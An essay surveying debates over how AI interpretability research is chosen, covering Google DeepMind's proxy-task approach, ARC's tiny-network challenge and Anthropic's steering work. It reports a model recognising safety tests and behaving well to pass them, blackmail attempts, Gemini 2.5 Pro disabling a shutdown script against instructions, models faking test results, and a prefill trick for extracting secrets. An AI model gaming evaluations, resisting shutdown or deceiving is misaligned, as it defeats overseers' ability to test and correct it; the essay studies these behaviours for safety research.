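Google DeepMind contrasts its SAE work with a quick result from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

A small team under Jack Lindsey tried to suppress this recognition with a technique called steering. The team compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one that suggested a test and one that didn't. The difference gave a direction, which they subtracted while the model was working. The measured rate of misalignment then rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this direction, which came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda's team says it would certainly have predicted in 2024 that SAEs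 would make this kind of task easier.

This problem was important in the sense used here, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether its safety tests still work. But the 8 percent figure doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests were contrived. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubts this but thinks researchers have to check for it. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it any more likely to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours under study.

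The project also began with curiosity, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Unlike in a typical toy project, they were experimenting with a new model that a company was about to release, so a surprise was likely to matter to somebody. Nanda's team now asks for a more convincing justification for projects on toy models or very small language models, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that larger systems don't share.

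### The case for full understanding

Four days after the team's post, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the older ambition of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argued that the field was still making plenty of progress, with researchers finding simpler and simpler mechanisms that matched a network's real behaviour under rigorous tests. He also said that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, someone who knew what the subtracted direction did inside the model could say whether subtracting it had revealed the misbehaviour or caused it.

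A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought that humans could not fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person could hold it all. A weaker but more realistic goal might be for a person to be able to answer any specific question about a system, given enough time. Someone would still have to decide which questions are worth the time.

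Another critic, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, objected to choosing research by its expected impact or by whether it will produce results within ten years. He expected such reasoning to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Like Gao's earlier example of language models, this one was chosen in hindsight. It doesn't show how many equally curious people found nothing, or whether alignment researchers have as much time as Newton did.

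In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford lists more recent interpretability findings that led to better AI systems. For example, discovering induction heads, the parts of a network that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next last time, helped researchers design better versions of a rival type of language model. Researchers first worked out induction heads in two-layer toy transformers, so a finding from a toy model can carry over to large ones. However, most of Potts's examples made systems more capable, not necessarily safer.

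The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, makes the most direct case for studying tiny models. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers set during training. ARC argues that researchers who hope to understand models with billions of parameters should first be able to understand models with a few hundred easily, which they can't yet do. The largest network ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, without success.

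These figures depend on a demanding idea of understanding. Nanda's adding network had more than 200,000 parameters, but he was looking for its algorithm. ARC wants to calculate how accurate a network is by reasoning from its parameters, and to do so at least as efficiently as someone who simply runs it on random examples. Its main test cases find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

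- A network with 10 parameters handles lists of two numbers and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC derived this from the parameters with a handful of operations, whereas measuring it by trial would take tens of thousands of examples.
- The 32-parameter network handles three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of random trials.
- The 432-parameter network handles ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of its sixteen neurons do, and used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. It still could not derive the accuracy of the original.

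The last case shows that someone can find a good algorithm for a task without knowing how a particular network does it. ARC has set the 432-parameter network as an open challenge, and two readers who took it up wrote that it had nerd-sniped them. Both reported partial explanations, one after what he called a big detour into tropical geometry.

Whether their time was well spent depends on whether a method that works on 432 parameters would work on far larger networks. ARC regards this kind of neuron-by-neuron analysis as a warm-up and is looking for an algorithm that would work at scale. Its challenge has a clear standard for success, unlike the SAE scores. ARC hopes the collection will either lead to better methods or help researchers "reckon with the magnitude of the challenge", so repeated failure would also be informative if people were willing to treat it as a reason to stop.

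## How far to follow curiosity, and how to check a problem's relevance

ARC can learn from repeated failure only if somebody decides beforehand when to stop. But any stopping rule may lead a researcher to drop a project a month before it would have worked. Such losses are serious if the best discoveries usually come from curiosity that nobody could have justified in advance. Researchers argued about this in December 2025, after Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would choose projects by how much they could help AI go well.

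### The defence of curiosity

In a comment replying to Google DeepMind, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that it is "nearly impossible" to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs before they happen. He asked readers to imagine Newton and Darwin predicting the effects of their own theories. He also thought that considering only plans that might work within ten years would create a sense of scarcity and tension.

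David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) makes a similar case using Galileo. In 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass, built his own, and soon improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then turned the telescope from this practical use to the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks neural networks offer a similar opportunity because they are a second example of intelligence, one that people can take apart. He thinks researchers should ask what thinking is even if they have no practical reason to.

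A reader objected to Bau's account of Galileo as idly curious, because Galileo had long worked on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help with them. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others, and edited his account. The corrected story supports a narrower kind of curiosity, in which someone with a major question in mind points a new instrument at something nobody has examined. In January 1610, Galileo took only about a week to work out that the points of light beside Jupiter were circling it, so a two-week deadline would not have stopped him. Darwin's work is harder to reconcile with deadlines, because he spent about twenty years on evolution before publishing.

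In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat linked 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health to later patents. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, while about 30 percent produced articles that later patents cited. Patents were about as likely to cite the results of basic research as those of applied research.

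This is evidence against treating basic research as a luxury, but it doesn't show that basic research does better. A patent citation shows that an inventor found a result relevant, not how much the result mattered. The evidence also transfers poorly to alignment. Expert reviewers had approved these grants, so even the basic ones were hardly undirected in Ngo's sense. Medicine also has an industry that can use a finding decades later, while alignment researchers may not have that much time.

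Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, agreed with Ngo that curiosity drives important discoveries, but said it had probably also been the main driver of AI progress until commercial incentives took over. He would therefore hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, and thought some of his own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done net harm. Ngo replied that the first AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field put that goal aside when it turned to scaling up neural networks and improving measurable results. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct in hindsight.

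Dai also argues that solving a real safety problem could do harm. Company leaders and governments understand some problems well enough to hold back a system until someone solves them. According to Dai, solving one of these brings the release forward, which leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't understand and would not wait for. He concludes that researchers should work on these less understood problems, and that making one of them obvious to leaders is almost as good as solving it. His argument depends on companies holding back a system when they see an unsolved problem. If they would release it anyway, solving the well-understood problem makes the release safer without bringing it forward.

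Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from marginal improvements. He disagreed with Ngo, who had complained that everyone seemed to have given up on solving alignment and settled for such improvements. Shah listed several current projects, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, that could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of this in advance.

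Ngo then clarified that he wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise beforehand. He thought engineering fixes might also reduce the risk, but only with some luck. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were nearly the only areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah said that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10 percent chance of making things worse, but he expected the field as a whole to reduce the risk substantially. Most progress could come in small steps even if the few largest discoveries came from curiosity. Ngo and Shah disagree about whether alignment needs the small steps or the large discoveries, and neither offered data.

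### Google DeepMind's position

Nanda's team concedes that curiosity is "genuinely powerful for generating research insights" and that the biggest breakthroughs might come from undirected exploration. Its members disagree about how much undirected exploration there should be, but agree that ideally some of the field should do it.

"It's easy to get nerd-sniped by interesting but unimportant problems," they write. They expect basic science to attract more people than its value justifies because so many researchers enjoy it, so they would like the next person deciding what to work on to choose something more practical.

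This argument depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and the team admits that it finds overcrowding hard to judge. It has the impression that most people in interpretability favour curiosity-driven science, but it is less sure how many are really trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Advice for the marginal researcher can also be wrong for a particular one. For example, the team believes many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas, but someone who gives up at the first setback needs the opposite advice.

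The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It particularly values research that would help within two to five years, because it thinks very capable AI could arrive that soon. Someone confident of having much longer could accept more of Ngo's argument, but the team thinks frequent feedback would speed up research even if such AI were twenty years away.

### From a goal to a test

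For a project with a definite aim, the team starts from a theory of change and picks a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help AI go well if achieved. The North Star usually concerns future systems that nobody can study yet, so the team turns it into a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal.

Suppose researchers want to catch an AI that is scheming against people. One North Star is identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. The search for a deliberately trained goal, which SAEs helped with, was a proxy task for this. Another is detecting deception, with the proxy task of catching today's models when they lie in natural situations, such as when they claim to have run a test they faked. This second proxy is less reliable because the researchers first have to establish that their examples really are deception. The team thinks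 it would be reasonable to leave lie detection alone until there are better examples.

To judge a proxy task, the team asks whether success on it would make them believe they had made progress toward the North Star. Better reconstruction scores for SAEs failed this test. A proxy task is most useful when a method that won't work on future systems would probably fail it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a method has a 50 percent chance of working on future systems, and that methods that will work pass the proxy task 90 percent of the time. If methods that won't work pass 80 percent of the time, a success raises the chance only to 53 percent. If they pass 20 percent of the time, it raises the chance to 82 percent.

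A fixed goal still leaves room for exploration. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns when every training example contains a misleading cue. Their proxy task was to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. They kept working on this problem through several unsuccessful methods and more than one dataset before finding that they could remove the parts of the model's internal activity that represented the unwanted concept.

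The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, and gives an example from its own work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer environment and was told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need more elaborate tools. The explanation may not cover other models, since another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

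One commenter used the streetlight joke to recommend the same approach. He wrote that you should look under the lamp post first because you will find the keys faster if they are there. This is sensible advice for choosing a method, where a failed attempt wastes an afternoon, but Wentworth was complaining about people who choose their whole problem that way.

### Exploring with a deadline

Projects that begin with curiosity have no proxy task at first, so the team relies on other checks. It starts in what it calls a "robustly useful setting", which resembles future systems in important ways and would be worth understanding under several theories of change. Examples include how models reason at length and why deployed models deceive people. Newly discovered behaviours are even better because fewer people have looked at them.

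The team then fixes the length of the exploration in advance, aiming to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. During that time researchers can follow whatever interests them, but every few days they should ask what the big idea is, whether they have found anything yet, and whether they are in a rabbit hole. At the end they should review their progress, ideally with someone outside the project, and look for a proxy task, which can be as simple as a prediction that changing one thing will have a particular effect. If they can't find one, they should move on or allow themselves one extension with its own deadline.

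The prediction should be about the model's behavior. Suppose someone finds an SAE feature that seems to represent a model's awareness of being tested. A chart of when the feature is active is weak evidence, because it depends on the same interpretation the researcher is trying to check. Stronger evidence would be an increase in blackmail when researchers steer the model with a direction made from test-related prompts, since anyone can count blackmail attempts.

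Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin found their proxy task late in a project the team supervised. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length, so they compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. Google DeepMind's account, which it describes as stylised, goes roughly as follows:

1. They took text written by the reasoning model and measured, word by word, how much the two models' predictions differed. Their measure was the KL divergence, which adds up p × ln(p/q) over every possible next word, where p and q are the probabilities the two models give it.
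2. The models mostly agreed. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider a step.
3. They gave the base model the text up to and including "Wait" and let it continue. It was fairly good at reconsidering.
4. They guessed that the base model already knew how to backtrack but not when.
5. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

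Some invented probabilities show why the differences at step 2 stood out. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 60 percent chance and the base model gives it 3 percent, the divergence is about 1.44 when all other words are counted as one alternative. In the middle of an ordinary sentence, the two models might give the most likely word 90 and 88 percent, and the divergence would be about 0.002.

The proxy task was to recover the reasoning model's performance while using that model as little as possible. Nobody had this task in mind at the start, but the team accepts proxy tasks devised afterwards. This is somewhat risky, because someone who already knows the results can choose a test that those results will pass. In this case, the researchers still had to build the combined model and test it, and it could have failed.

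That test checked whether the explanation was true, but its relevance to AI going well depended on the choice of setting. The team argues that the proxy task needed no further connection to safety because reasoning models were already important to understand. But it also calls the idea of a robustly useful setting fuzzy and subjective, so a researcher who loves a puzzle could probably find a setting that seems to justify working on it.

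The team often advises less experienced researchers to compromise by picking a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days, and then reconsidering the task. It did this itself with records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, which could have been useful for many things. The team found the work much less productive before it had a goal in mind. With a goal, it found that the model showed some awareness of being tested. It also found odder behaviour, such as the model becoming frustrated and writing "My trust in reality is fading".

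### Where the checks can fail

Researchers who work hard to improve a proxy may improve only the proxy. The team's example is a lie detector that gets an excellent score by catching a model that writes "I should lie now", but misses a model that plans its deception more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's new direction, considers this the one risk present throughout the approach. The team's remedy is to keep asking how the proxy could improve without progress on the North Star, and to replace the proxy when that happens. This takes judgment, so having a proxy task doesn't remove the risk for researchers who have stopped asking.

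Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misbehaviour is a good example of a number that researchers should not optimise directly. A team that searched for whatever raised this rate the most would probably have found a way to cause misbehaviour. Anthropic could safely optimise only the intermediate step, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and then had to accept the resulting rate.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods require more resources to use than methods that look only at a model's outputs, yet have to beat them on the same tasks. It argues that researchers will end up keeping the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly, as the search for a hidden goal does. The team would also welcome a complex method that did better on an important task.

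Another commenter doubted that today's real models are the best ones to study. One way to get a secret out of a model is to start its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This may work now only because current models don't recognize the trick. The commenter proposed training a model to recognize it and testing the method on that model, which might reverse the conclusion about whether the method is useful. In the replies, the two sides came close to agreeing that real models are better for open-ended exploration, and that specially trained ones can test a specific prediction about future systems.

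Some problems give no useful feedback within weeks. The team allows longer time-boxes for work such as designing new kinds of network, and says two weeks can be just a time to check in. A researcher can also keep the same difficult problem and try a new approach every two weeks. That would help someone like Wentworth's Alice, who abandoned her problem, but only if she could tell a promising approach from a hopeless one within two weeks.

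The team usually prefers to wait for more capable models when even the best available proxy tasks are very limited. Its example is detecting deception in models that might one day reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Waiting makes sense if the dangerous systems resemble earlier ones that people can study safely, but the feedback may arrive too late if Soares is right about the sharp left turn. A commenter suggested an exception for researchers who can explain why their problem has no good proxy task and why it is worth pursuing anyway. The reply was that this is reasonable but a high bar.

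Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people at the time, is the most successful exception to the procedure. Its members take an interesting question and try whatever occurs to them until they understand what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

Christina Lu led a project that began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually they noticed that the main direction in which the model's internal activity varied seemed to correspond to how much it was acting as the assistant. They could then test whether holding the activity high in that direction would make the model harder to trick into breaking its rules, without making it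 less capable. Google DeepMind thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning. Under Google DeepMind's own default rule, they would have had to justify an extension after two weeks.

Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to access. The team's members are among the first people to examine the internals of a new frontier model, and they can read training records that outsiders never see. They are likely to find something interesting wherever they look, so they have less need to give up quickly. They also have very good taste in which leads to follow. Google DeepMind considers these good reasons to relax its rules but doubts that they apply to many of its readers. A student with a small public model can't get that access, and she may not find out whether she has the taste until she has spent the two months.
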